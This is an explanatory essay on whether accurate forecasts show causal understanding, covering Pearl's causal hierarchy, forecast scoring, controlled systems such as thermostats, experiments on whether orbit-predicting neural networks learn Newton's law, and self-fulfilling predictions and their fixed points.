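# Predictive accuracy and causal understanding of systems an agent controls

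## Prediction, intervention and control: the basic notions

People use barometers to forecast storms because air pressure usually falls before a storm arrives, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one. Someone can therefore use a barometer to predict the weather fairly well without being able to change it, and perhaps without knowing why the forecasts come true. The same gap between predicting a system and understanding its causes exists in medicine, economics and engineering. People still tend to treat accurate forecasts as a sign that the forecaster understands how the system works. It is harder to tell whether they are right when the forecaster can also act on the system, because the forecaster's own actions are then part of what has to be predicted.

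### Observing a value and setting it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) takes the barometer example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1969). A drop in air pressure lowers the barometer's reading and helps to bring on a storm, but neither effect causes the other. In a causal graph, each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another when the first variable directly affects the second. Here arrows run from the pressure to the reading and to the storm, and no arrow joins the reading and the storm.

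Suppose that the pressure is low on 20 of every 100 days, and that a storm comes on 16 of those 20 days and on 4 of the other 80. Suppose also that the barometer reads low on exactly the low-pressure days. The conditional probability P(Y | X) is the probability that X and Y both happen, divided by the probability of X. So P(storm | reading low) is 0.16 / 0.20, or 0.8, while the probability of a storm on a day picked at random is 0.2.

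Someone who fixes the needle at "low" every day, whatever the weather, is making an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside and cutting its link to its usual causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, writes this as do(X = x). Fixing the needle doesn't change the air pressure, so P(storm | do(reading low)) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2, and the needle's position no longer carries any information about storms.

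*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule behind this sum. The joint probability of all the variables is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. For the barometer, that product is P(pressure) × P(reading | pressure) × P(storm | pressure). An intervention on the reading deletes the middle factor and leaves the other two unchanged.

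Observing X and setting X can imply different probabilities for Y even when X causes Y. Kaddour and colleagues discuss Pearl's example, in which the season affects both how long a sprinkler runs and how much rain falls, and both the sprinkler and the rain make the pavement slippery. Someone who notices that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes learns something about the season, and so about the rain, but someone who turns it on for ten minutes does not. The probability of a slippery pavement therefore differs between the two cases, and a forecaster who estimates the sprinkler's effect directly from the observed days will be right that it has an effect but wrong about its size.

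Woodward (2007), in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, requires that an intervention on X change Y, if at all, only through the change in X. Some deliberate acts fail this test. Lowering a barometer reading by lowering the air pressure fails because the pressure also affects storms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes another failure, in which an experimenter looks at the pressure and then chooses to set the dial to match. The experimenter chooses freely, but the dial setting still correlates with storms. An agent that acts on what it observes is often in the same position, so the record of its actions and what followed them mixes the effects of the actions with the effects of whatever prompted them.

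### Three levels of causal question

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels. The lowest is association, or seeing, which includes questions such as how likely a storm is given a low barometer reading, or how likely a disease is given a symptom. These questions have the form P(y | x) and can be answered from past observations.

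The middle level is intervention, or doing, written P(y | do(x)). Pearl's example is the question of what would happen if a shop doubled the price of a product. The shop's sales records may include times when the price was high, but market conditions drove those prices up, and customers may respond differently when the shop raises the price on its own initiative.

The top level is the counterfactual, or imagining. It covers questions such as whether a patient whose headache went away after taking aspirin would have recovered without it. Pearl writes these questions as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. A controlled trial can establish how often aspirin works, but nobody can observe what would have happened to this patient without it.

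A model sufficient to answer questions at one level of Pearl's hierarchy is also sufficient for questions at the levels below it. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that the reverse almost never holds. Inferring the effects of interventions from observations therefore requires assumptions beyond those of ordinary statistics. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) include this requirement in their definition of causal inference.

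Everyday language hides the difference between the levels. "If the barometer were low, there would be a storm" is true if the speaker is inferring the pressure from the barometer and the weather from the pressure, but false if the speaker is imagining someone moving the needle. Woodward argues that causal claims concern the second interpretation.

### What counts as causal understanding

Woodward and Pearl defend somewhat different forms of the interventionist account, on which causal understanding is knowledge of how a system would respond to interventions, including untried ones. For Woodward, this means knowing which interventions on X will change Y, how they will change it, and under what background circumstances. Such understanding comes in degrees. A driver who knows that pressing the accelerator makes the car go faster has some, and an engineer who can work out what a different gearbox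 would do has more.

Pearl represents causal knowledge as a set of equations, each describing one mechanism that can change without affecting the others. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Someone with the right equations can calculate how the system would respond to an untried action, which is not generally possible from past observations alone.

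Woodward's account does not limit how people acquire causal knowledge, which can come from passive observation, instruction or background knowledge. It also does not require that anyone be able to carry out the intervention. For example, the moon's gravity causes the tides even though nobody can move the moon. Someone who concludes from observation alone that smoking causes cancer is still committed to a claim about what would happen if people were made to smoke less.

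Other philosophers add that to understand something, a person must grasp how the facts are related and be able to reason with them in new cases. They disagree about whether someone can come to understand something by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) surveys these views. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) proposes a less demanding notion, in which an internal model that tracks real regularities and supports reliable prediction is enough for understanding.

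### Measures of predictive accuracy

Predictive accuracy is how closely forecasts match what happens, and it depends on the measure used. For probability forecasts, a common measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and the worst is 1, which a forecaster gets by being certain and wrong every time.

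Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tried the score on ten actual forecasts of rain. It rained on three of the occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19, better than the 0.42 a forecaster would have scored by saying 30% every time. Brier counted the errors for both "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score, so on the modern scale the scores are about 0.10 and 0.21.

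The Brier score is proper, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating the true probability. If the true probability is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p equals q, so exaggerating and hedging both worsen the expected score. The forecaster cannot affect the second term, which varies with q and so makes scores hard to compare across subjects. Always forecasting the base rate gives an average score of 0.25 for an event that happens half the time and about 0.01 for one that happens once in a hundred times, though neither forecast takes any skill.

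Calibration is the property that events given probability p happen a fraction p of the time. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, gives an example with 64 forecasts:

| Forecast probability | Number of forecasts | Times the event happened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 25% | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 75% | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| 100% | 8 | 7 | 88% |

The 75% forecasts are exactly calibrated, and the 50% forecasts are nearly so. The forecasts made with certainty are overconfident, since events given a probability of zero happened a quarter of the time. The overall Brier score is 0.199, of which miscalibration accounts for only 0.012.

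Good calibration is easy to achieve. In the storm example, a forecaster who says 20% every day is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one day from another. This forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the share of pairs, each made up of one case with the event and one without, in which the case with the event received the higher probability. A tie counts as half.

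Suppose that two stormy days had forecasts of 0.8 and 0.4, and three calm days had forecasts of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the six pairs of a stormy day and a calm day, the stormy day has the higher forecast in all but one (0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means a perfect ordering. The AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so dividing all five by ten leaves it at 0.83, although the Brier score worsens from 0.14 to 0.35.

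Real forecasts can do well on one measure and badly on another. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, examined ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, the model had a high AUC of 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied.

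The barometer does well on all of these measures. A forecaster who says 80% when the reading is low and 5% otherwise is perfectly calibrated on the invented numbers above, with an AUC of 0.875 and a Brier score of 0.07, compared with 0.16 for always forecasting the base rate. All three measures describe performance at the level of seeing, because none of their definitions involves do(X).

### A controlled system: the heated house

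A controlled system is one whose behaviour is partly set by an agent that observes it and acts on it. The agent can be a person, an organisation or a simple device. Kennaway's examples of control systems in *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) include a room thermostat, a car's cruise control and the processes that keep a mammal's body temperature steady. He excludes a nail that holds something in place, because a control system must use a source of energy to actively keep some quantity near a set value.

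In a heated house, the controlled variable is the indoor temperature, and the target value is the thermostat setting, say 20°C. The action is the boiler's heat output. The disturbance is every other influence on the indoor temperature, such as the weather, an open window or a room full of guests. The policy is the rule the thermostat uses to set the action based on what it measures. A crude policy would switch the boiler on below 19°C and off above 21°C.

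Kennaway analyses a smoother policy, which changes the boiler's output at a rate proportional to the target minus the current temperature, so the output rises when the house is too cold and falls when it is too warm. In his simplest model, the temperature is the sum of the action (the warming from the boiler) and the disturbance (the temperature the house would have without heating). If the unheated house would be at 8°C and the target is 20°C, the boiler settles at an output that adds 12 degrees. If a cold night lowers the unheated temperature to 3°C, the house begins to cool, and the output climbs until it adds 17 degrees and the house is back at 20°C. When the policy adjusts the output quickly compared with changes in the weather, the dip is too small for anyone indoors to notice. As a result, the boiler's output can show almost no correlation with the temperature it controls.

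Fixing the boiler at full power all winter is a single intervention, and it would stop the temperature from affecting the boiler. The thermostat instead follows a policy in which each action depends on the temperature it has just observed.

### Three ways a forecaster can affect the outcome

A weather forecaster cannot change the weather, but many forecasters can change what they forecast, and they do so by different routes.

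The first route is through people who hear the prediction and act on it. A newspaper predicts that a shop will run out of flour, and readers hurry to buy some and empty the shelves. The newspaper bought no flour itself, so its forecast affected the stock only through the readers who believed it. The forecast would have had no effect if the editor had not published it.

A forecast can also matter because someone bases a decision on it, even if the public never learns of it. Doctors often use ADNEX with a threshold of 10%, favouring more extensive surgery when the predicted probability of cancer is at or above that level. Van Calster and colleagues explain that this means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each one that treats a cancer. The decision changes the patient's prospects but not what was forecast, because the tumour was already malignant or benign before surgery. Many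 other medical models forecast a future event, such as a complication or death. A doctor who treats the patient because of a bad forecast may then prevent the event the model predicted.

The third route is to steer the outcome directly. A householder who predicts that the living room will be at 20°C tomorrow morning will almost certainly be right, because the thermostat will correct for any overnight change in temperature. Nobody has to hear the prediction or act on it, and the room would reach 20°C even if nobody had made one.

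One institution can use all three routes at once. A central bank publishes an inflation forecast, which affects the wages and prices people agree on. It consults the same forecast when it sets interest rates, which it does to bring inflation to a target.

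## When a forecasting record is evidence of understanding

People who trust a successful forecaster to explain how a system works are inferring that the forecaster probably has a correct causal model of it. Their inference assumes that the forecasts came true and that they probably would not have if the forecaster had lacked such a model. Anyone can check the first premise by scoring the forecasts, but checking the second also requires knowing how well a forecaster without such a model would have done.

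### The argument as a likelihood ratio

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much depends on the second premise. The odds that the forecaster understands the system, after a success, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a likelihood ratio:

P(success | understanding) / P(success | no understanding)

Suppose an observer starts with a probability of 0.5 that a forecaster understands the system. Suppose also that the forecaster would succeed with probability 0.9 if it understood the system and 0.3 if it didn't. The likelihood ratio for a success is 3, so if the forecaster succeeds, the odds that it understands the system go from 1:1 to 3:1, and the probability rises to 0.75. If the observer had started at 0.1, the same success would have raised the probability only to 0.25.

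Now suppose a forecaster who doesn't understand the system can still bring about the outcome, as someone forecasting tomorrow's indoor temperature can by setting the thermostat. The probability of success without understanding is then also 0.9. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a successful forecast leaves the observer's probability that the forecaster understands the system at 0.5.

A longer record does not help if success is equally likely with or without understanding. Three independent successes, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, multiply the odds of understanding by 27, which raises the observer's probability from 0.5 to about 0.96, but three hundred successes with a ratio of 1 change nothing. Successes are also often not independent. Someone who has found one reliable correlation will keep succeeding because of it, so later successes add much less evidence than the first few.

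### Why novel predictions may count for more

Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, compare three scientists. The first derives a prediction from her theory, tests it and is right. The second collects the evidence first and then changes her theory to fit it. The third does the same as the second in secret, then announces the result as a prediction and repeats the experiment in public. Most people would say the third scientist has cheated, but her lie gains her theory undeserved support only if a successful prediction supports a theory more than a fit to known evidence does.

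Predictivists think that evidence supports a theory more when the theory predicted it than when the theory was built to fit it, and accommodationists think that this makes no difference. Both sides usually count a prediction as novel if the theorist did not use the evidence in building the theory, even if other people already knew about it. Strong predictivists hold that novel success has value in itself. Weak predictivists treat it as a sign of some other virtue, such as explanatory power, and would ignore it if they could assess that virtue directly.

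One such virtue is avoiding overfitting. A curve with enough adjustable terms can pass through every point on a graph, but it then fits the errors in the data as well as the pattern and tends to miss the next point. A forecaster with a flexible enough formula can therefore match past data with or without understanding, so the likelihood ratio for such a match is near 1. Flexibility helps much less in predicting data the forecaster has not seen.

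The Akaike information criterion, a formula that penalises a curve for each adjustable term, guards against overfitting without new data. The philosophers Hitchcock and Sober conclude that novel prediction adds nothing once a curve meets the criterion. Douglas and Magnus reply that the formula depends on assumptions that may not hold. They also think that successful novel prediction is a sign of different virtues depending on whether scientists are fitting a curve, testing a theory or judging a whole framework.

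Supporters of the opposing view include John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes. *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science* (Syrjänen, 2022) sets out their side's two main objections to predictivism. First, whether evidence was novel depends on the theorist's biography. Astronomers confirmed in 1919 that the sun bends starlight, as Einstein had predicted, but it would be odd to trust general relativity less if he had known of the bending beforehand. Second, predictivism seems to give theorists a reason not to use all the evidence they have.

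Syrjänen accepts that overfitting is a real problem but finds that novel prediction has its own problems and at most a small advantage. One is selection. When many theories compete for a long time, some will make successful novel predictions by luck. If 1,024 people each forecast ten tosses of a fair coin, on average one will get all ten right. An observer who meets only that person will see a perfect record of novel predictions.

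Syrjänen would rather judge a theory by its content and by how its predictions follow from it. That is reasonable when observers can inspect the theory. When they cannot see how a forecaster reached the predictions, they tend to rely on the forecasting record, and then it matters whether the forecaster had already seen the answers. Douglas and Magnus make a similar point about scientists, who never have a complete view of a theory and its evidence.

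Overfitting is only one way to predict well without understanding. Someone who forecasts next year's storms from a barometer is making novel predictions, and they will be as accurate as last year's even if the forecaster believes that the needle causes the storms.

### Two causal models with the same observations

We can compare two causal models using the barometer numbers from the previous section. In both, low pressure lowers the reading, and as before, the reading is low on exactly the low-pressure days. In the first model, low pressure also causes storms, but in the second, the low reading causes them.

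| Probability | Pressure causes storms | Reading causes storms |
|---|---|---|
| Low reading | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Storm, given a low reading | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Storm, given any other reading | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Storm, after do(reading low) | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The models agree on every probability that anyone could observe without touching the barometer, including those that involve the pressure. Forecasters who used them would therefore make the same forecasts and earn the same scores for accuracy, calibration and discrimination. They would disagree only about what happens when someone holds the needle at "low". A faulty barometer would help distinguish the models, because its reading would sometimes differ from the pressure, but only if someone recorded the pressure.

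Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem shows that this kind of ambiguity is normal. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a formal statement. Let M* be the true causal model, and write L₁(M) for all the observational probabilities that a model M implies and L₂(M) for all its interventional ones. The second level "collapses" to the first if every model M with L₁(M) = L₁(M*) also has L₂(M) = L₂(M*), which means that observations are enough to determine the effects of every intervention. According to the theorem, the set of true models for which this happens has measure zero, in the same sense that a number drawn at random from between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being exactly one half.

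*A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) gives a plainer version, in which any model that answers observational questions has an alternative that gives the same answers to those questions but different answers about interventions. The two models may still agree about some interventions, and the alternative may be far-fetched. Anyone who knows how a barometer works would reject the second model in the table, but that knowledge does not come from the record of readings and storms.

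Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, mention a known result that observations alone determine the whole causal model if there are no hidden common causes, all effects are linear, and the random noise does not follow a bell curve. But they also prove that no statistical test could verify assumptions strong enough to license causal conclusions in general. Knowing the order of events does not remove this difficulty.

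As long as nobody intervenes, a forecaster with the wrong causal model can be exactly as likely to succeed as one with the right model. This weakens the second premise of the argument from success, but the theorem does not establish how often real forecasters have a wrong model that predicts equally well.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the seventeenth century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This allowed him to predict where the planets would be, but it did not explain their paths. Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The law also applies to many problems besides planetary orbits.

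Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's law. They used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 109 million adjustable parameters. They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences, each listing the successive positions of the bodies in one solar system. Its only task was to predict what came next. On solar systems outside the training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

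The researchers then looked at how the network generalised from small amounts of new data. In Newton's mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine what happens next. A network that relied on these quantities should make similar predictions for orbits in similar states. The researchers created 100 small data sets of numbers calculated from the true states and retrained a separate copy of the network on each. The copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

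In a second test, the team retrained the network to output the gravitational force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the correct force at 1% of the points. It did badly on the rest. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law implied by its answers. The search found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model that had the true masses, positions and velocities, so the task was possible.

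Vafa and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on the board game Othello. When they retrained one to reconstruct the board from the list of moves, the board it produced was often wrong but still had the same legal next moves as the real one. The network had apparently kept only the information about the board that it needed to predict the next move.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) dispute the orbit result in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. They argue that the retraining destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the experiment but left the trained network unchanged, and fitted a linear formula to estimate the force from the network's internal activity. In 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.05 after full retraining. A linear formula fitted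 to the raw positions reached 0.45, so some of the accuracy came from the network's own processing.

Retraining can also make a network look better than it is. In a supernova simulation, Internò and colleagues found almost no trace of the relevant physics in networks that predicted poorly (a correlation of about 0.2). Retraining raised the correlation to 0.71, apparently by teaching the networks the answer during the test.

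This is a serious objection to the claim that the orbit network contained nothing like Newton's force. It is weaker evidence that the network used the force to make its predictions. Vafa and colleagues point out that a researcher may be able to read many quantities from a network's activity without being able to tell which ones affect its output. Neither experiment had a network predict where a planet would go if something knocked it out of its orbit, which would be a more direct test of causal understanding.

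Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the original network's input format, which treated each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate labels, so the network had to learn which labels were close together in space. When they used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up, the result depended on how much of the past the network was given.

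The network given 100 past positions represented the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). The network given only two represented the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. The first network, which resembled Kepler, made more accurate forecasts because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Someone choosing by forecasting record would therefore have picked the network whose internal quantities were further from Newton's law.

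Freeborn, who defends a less demanding notion of understanding than the interventionist one, calls this kind of mixed result "fractured understanding." The hypothesis is that deep learning systems often understand things, but their competence consists of many locally reliable fragments instead of a few reusable principles. Freeborn does not claim that this is enough for causal explanation.

### Accurate forecasts and the choice of action

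A college that could forecast perfectly which students will drop out would still have to decide how to help them. Liu, Barocas and colleagues study this problem in *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*, using a model in which hidden states determine an outcome and a planner chooses what to measure before acting. The best measurement for forecasting the outcome may not be the best one for improving it.

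In their main example, a good outcome requires two conditions. For students, these could be enough free time and a grasp of the mathematics the course assumes. Suppose each student has a 0.25 probability of lacking each one, independently of the other. Of 16 typical students, nine have both and will stay, three lack only time, three lack only the mathematics, and one lacks both. Financial aid gives a student enough time by replacing the income from a job, and tutoring teaches the mathematics. Each costs half of what keeping one student is worth.

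The college can make only one yes-or-no measurement of each student. The formulas in the paper then give these results:

| What the college learns | Correct forecasts, out of 16 | Best action | Extra students who stay | Net gain, in students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the student will stay | 16 | Help nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the student has enough time | 13 | Give aid to the 4 without time | 3 | 1 |
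| Whether the student lacks only the mathematics | 12 | Tutor those 3 | 3 | 1.5 |

The perfect forecast identifies the seven students who will leave, but not what each one needs. Tutoring all seven would keep three but cost as much as keeping 3.5 students is worth, so the college does better to help nobody. The least accurate of the three measurements is the most useful, because everyone it identifies benefits from the same action. At lower costs the perfect forecast has some value, but never more than either of the other two.

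Liu, Barocas and colleagues consider outcomes and states that take only two values. They prove that predicting the outcome is the best single guide to action, whatever the action costs, only if one action would secure the good outcome for everybody. Tutoring would meet this condition if it kept every student at the college, whatever else was wrong. Otherwise, some measurement is more useful than a perfect forecast, provided that acting costs less than the good outcome is worth. They prove a similar result for planners who can take several measurements.

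The planner in this model already knows how the states produce the outcome. The college understands the causes of dropping out in general, but it cannot learn from the forecast which cause applies to a particular student. In practice, a forecaster might have reached the perfect forecast by checking both time and mathematics, and would then know whom to help. The college cannot get that knowledge from the forecast alone, and the forecast's accuracy does not show that the forecaster has it.

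### Forecasts under changed conditions

Defenders of the argument from success can reply that these objections concern only one kind of forecasting record, and an easy one to achieve. Success that continues when conditions change and when people intervene is much harder to explain unless the forecaster has some causal understanding.

A century of ordinary weather records fits the two barometer models equally well, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. Suppose instead that someone holds the needle at "low" on ten randomly chosen days, and storms come on two of them. The chance of a storm on each day was 0.2 if pressure causes storms and 0.8 if the reading causes them. This result is therefore 4⁶, or 4,096, times as likely under the pressure model as under the reading model.

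The experimenter has to choose the days at random, because matching the needle to the weather would make the wrong model appear to pass. The forecaster also has to commit to a forecast beforehand, since almost any model can be made to fit the result afterwards.

A single intervention is not enough. A forecaster who says 20% every day, and knows nothing about air pressure, would also be right about the ten days with the fixed needle. To rule this forecaster out, the tests must include both changes that affect storms and changes that don't. If an agent controls the system, the tests must also vary its policy, because some wrong models give the right answers under only one policy. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) examines how far an investigator must move from the observed conditions to settle such disagreements between models.

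A test case can be new to a model but still fall under conditions the model was trained on. Vafa and colleagues tested their network's forecasts on solar systems it had not seen, but these came from the same simulation as the training data. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, tested planetary models on orbits with altered shapes, but those shapes lay within the range covered in training. Success within that range is weaker evidence of understanding than success outside it.

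Their other experiments used a more demanding test. They trained networks to predict a pendulum's motion one step ahead from images, then ran each network for 400 steps on its own predictions. The standard network's typical error in the angle was about 50 degrees, compared with about 13 degrees for a network that calculated the motion from mechanical equations it had learned.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, came closer to testing interventions. They adapted six video-generating models to predict how a hanging object moves when something shakes its support, such as an earthquake shaking a ceiling. They trained the models to match example videos, with no separate reward for obeying physical laws. One model, Wan, predicted the motion accurately and generalized to kinds of shaking, objects and scenes that were not in its training data. In a harder test,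 the object started at an angle of 60 degrees. Five of the six models followed the true motion after seeing two seconds of it, but only Wan did so from a single frame, and only in three of its four training runs.

A model that had only memorised typical swinging would probably have failed these tests, so passing them is better evidence of causal understanding than a high score on familiar videos. But the tests involved only shaking hanging objects, so they provide little evidence of how the same model would handle a collision or a broken string.

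The models in that experiment could not influence the motion they were predicting. When a forecaster can influence what it predicts, even accurate forecasts under many changed conditions can be weak evidence of understanding. The householder with a thermostat can forecast the indoor temperature correctly in any weather without knowing how the house loses heat.

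## Forecasts that change the outcome they forecast

The newspaper forecast that emptied the shop of flour was a performative prediction, one that changes the probability of the outcome it predicts. Such a prediction is self-fulfilling if it helps make itself true and self-defeating if it helps make itself false. A forecaster can be wrong about the system and still have a self-fulfilling forecast come true, or be right about it and have a self-defeating forecast fail.

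### From Venn to Romanos

*Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) traces the idea that forecasts can change their own outcomes to the logician John Venn, who noted in 1866 that publishing general observations about people's conduct may influence that conduct. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because a public forecast can defeat itself.

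The sociologist Robert Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. His classic example is a bank run, in which depositors hear that a sound bank is about to fail and make it fail by withdrawing their money. Merton's definition requires the original belief to be false. The philosopher Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the mythical king whose parents abandoned him because of a prophecy and so helped fulfil it.

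In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered Morgenstern by proving that a forecaster who allows for the public's reaction can often publish a forecast that still comes true. Simon wrote about election polls, which may draw voters towards the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (an underdog effect).

Philosophers then debated whether such predictions separate the social sciences from the natural sciences. Roger Buck, who called them reflexive predictions in 1963, counted only those that affect their outcome by becoming public. George Romanos objected in 1973 that a prediction can also affect its outcome when someone acts on it privately, and King and Mertens agree. The effect may also occur outside human society. Ortmann, in *But what is ‘Performativity of Science’?*, cites an argument that people influenced the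 evolution of wolves by sorting them into tame and untamed, which helped to produce the dog.

### Predictions that hide their own mistakes

In 1968 the psychologists Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson reported an experiment at a school they called Oak School. They gave the children an intelligence test and told the teachers that it identified pupils who were about to "bloom", but they had picked these pupils, about a fifth of the school, at random. Eight months later, the named children had gained significantly more IQ points than the others, apparently because the teachers treated them differently. King and Mertens use the case as their main example but note that later reviewers warned against overstating the size of such effects.

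They identify four elements of a self-fulfilling prediction:

1. Someone treats the prediction as credible. The reason may be good evidence, but it may also be the forecaster's reputation, or the lack of any other prediction.
2. Someone employs it, for example by publishing it, acting on it or simply coming to expect the outcome.
3. The system is sensitive to the way people employ the prediction.
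4. The predicted outcome happens because of that employment.

The third element covers two different processes. A teacher who expects a pupil to do well may set harder exercises, so the pupil learns more. Or the teacher may mark the pupil's essays more generously, which raises the grade without the pupil learning more. A multiple-choice test with a fixed answer key largely prevents the second process but not the first.

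King and Mertens also drop Merton's requirement that the prediction start out false. Suppose the harder exercises motivate a pupil who would otherwise have found another motivation and done equally well. The prediction still caused the success, just as a careless bonfire can cause a forest fire shortly before lightning would have started one. We can distinguish this case from one in which the prediction changed the result only by knowing what would have happened without the prediction.

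King and Mertens mainly argue that a self-fulfilling prediction produces no error signal. People usually discover that a forecasting method is bad when its forecasts fail, but if acting on the forecasts makes them come true, nobody has a reason to look for a mistake. King and Mertens imagine police captains who unknowingly receive random forecasts of where crime will be high. Only the captains who do not send extra patrols to the named areas discover that something is wrong.

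A worthless forecasting method can look good if people believe its forecasts. Suppose that pupils pass an exam with probability 0.8 if their teachers expect them to do well and 0.5 otherwise. A consultant picks half of the pupils by tossing a coin, and forecasts an 80% chance of passing for them and 50% for the rest. The teachers believe the forecasts, and 80% of the chosen pupils and 50% of the others pass. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated and have some discrimination, although the consultant knows nothing about any of the pupils. A consultant who could recognise promising pupils might do no better, in which case this success would be about equally likely with or without that skill (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

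The school can test this by keeping the list from the teachers. If the teachers had no expectations to act on, the named pupils would pass no more often than the others. King and Mertens point out that people who need forecasts for practical purposes often cannot wait for a controlled trial, so they check past forecasts against outcomes instead. This is normally sensible, but here it makes matters worse, because each apparent success makes people more willing to rely on the same source. If the forecaster also uses the outcomes as data for the next forecasts, the original error can spread to those too.

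The lack of an error signal is a matter of degree. A teacher's expectations do not guarantee that a pupil will pass, so some forecasts will still fail. Self-defeating forecasts produce many visible errors, which may lead the forecaster to notice that the forecasts affect the outcome. The danger King and Mertens describe is greatest when the people who make the forecasts are separate from those who use them, because neither group sees the whole process.

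### The forecast that allows for its own effect

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon's answer to Morgenstern is easiest to follow with one event and one published forecast. Let f be the forecast probability, and let g(f) be the probability of the event after people have heard the forecast. Suppose that

g(f) = 0.2 + 0.5f

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.2 when the forecast is zero, and every ten percentage points added to the forecast raise that probability by five points. A forecast f then gives the event a probability of g(f) = 0.2 + 0.5f. If the forecast is 20%, the event happens 30% of the time. The forecast is right only if f = g(f), and the only solution is f = 0.4. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of g.

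The forecaster can reach 0.4 without knowing the formula by repeatedly observing how often the event happens and publishing that frequency as the next forecast. If the first forecast is 0 and each round has enough observations, the forecasts are 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.35, 0.375 and so on. The distance from 0.4 halves each time.

A forecaster who arrives at 40% in this way may believe that the event has a 40% chance whatever anyone says about it. As long as the published forecast stays at 40%, the record will be consistent with this belief. The belief is wrong only about what would happen if someone changed the forecast. If someone published 10% instead, the event's probability would be 25% according to the formula, but the forecaster would still expect 40%. The earlier forecasts contain evidence of the mistake, but a forecaster who attributes the rising frequencies to a changing world will miss it.

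Some responses have more than one fixed point. Suppose that when depositors hear a forecast f of the probability that their bank will fail, the actual probability becomes g(f) = 3f² − 2f³. A forecast near 0 reassures them, and one near 1 frightens them. The fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1. An economist can therefore have a perfect score by forecasting either certain survival or certain failure, as long as that is the forecast depositors hear. Repeated refitting from 0.4 gives 0.35, then 0.28, and approaches 0, while refitting from 0.6 approaches 1.

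### When no forecast is right

Suppose a traffic service publishes the probability of a jam on a mountain road. If the forecast is below 50%, every driver takes the road and a jam is certain. If it is 50% or higher, they all stay away and there is no jam. No forecast therefore equals the probability it produces. If the service starts by publishing 0% and then always publishes the last observed frequency, its forecasts will alternate between 0% and 100% indefinitely.

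The jump at 50% causes the problem, which cannot occur when the response g is continuous. Because g(f) is a probability between 0 and 1, the difference h(f) = g(f) − f is at least 0 at f = 0 and at most 0 at f = 1. If g is continuous, h is too, so h must equal zero for some forecast f from 0 to 1, and there g(f) = f. In the traffic example, h jumps from about +0.5 to −0.5 without passing through zero.

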